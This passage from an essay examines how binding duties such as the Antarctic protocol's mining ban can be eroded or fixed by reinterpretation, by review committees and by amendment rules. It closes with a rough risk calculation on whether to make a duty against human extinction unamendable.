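A new interpretation of the mining ban can let a government prepare for mining without any change to the text. The operators of the Russian state's survey ship *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky* claim it has mapped billions of tons of Antarctic oil and gas. Russia maintains that this is scientific research, which Article 7 permits, and so does South Africa, where the ship has docked. Flamm and Hemmings point out that the protocol never defines scientific research. The abandoned 1988 convention did distinguish it from prospecting, but it is uncertain how far that distinction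 still applies.

Reinterpreting a rule can also fix it. A white paper from Kobe University finds it unclear how the protocol's environmental assessments apply to controlled nuclear technologies. It recommends that governments agree on an interpretation, perhaps in a non-binding resolution, so that they don't need a formal amendment.

Russia interprets the exception by itself and in its own favour, whereas the Kobe proposal needs consensus. The protocol also lets a country take a dispute about the mining ban to an international court or tribunal if the parties cannot agree within a year of consultation on how to resolve it. A duty is harder to erode when an outside judge interprets it than when each member interprets it for itself, although the judge can also be mistaken.

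Precise wording leaves less to interpret, but it is more likely to go out of date. The ban on nuclear explosions in space, for example, is easy to apply but makes no exception for deflecting asteroids. People are very unlikely to regret a broad duty to prevent human extinction, but they would still have to decide which experiments it forbids.

The body that looks for errors in a safeguard can be separate from the one that corrects them. The protocol's Committee for Environmental Protection advises on whether the existing measures work and whether governments should strengthen them. Its reports are public, but it cannot change any rule. A permanent safeguard could have a similar committee to question the duty itself. Anyone who wanted to repeal the duty would gain little by taking control of the committee, because repeal would still have to go through a slower procedure.

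If no such procedure exists, the committee's discovery can lead only to disobedience or a strained interpretation. Whether to have one depends on whether people are more likely to abandon a sound duty or to be stuck with a harmful one. If they had a 0.01% chance per century of wrongly abandoning a sound duty, the cumulative chance over 10,000 years would be about 1%. If the two errors are equally bad, making the duty unamendable is worthwhile only if there is less than a 1% chance that, over the same period, it would become harmful and people would have corrected it. This would be plausible for a duty to prevent extinction, but much less plausible for a list of banned technologies.
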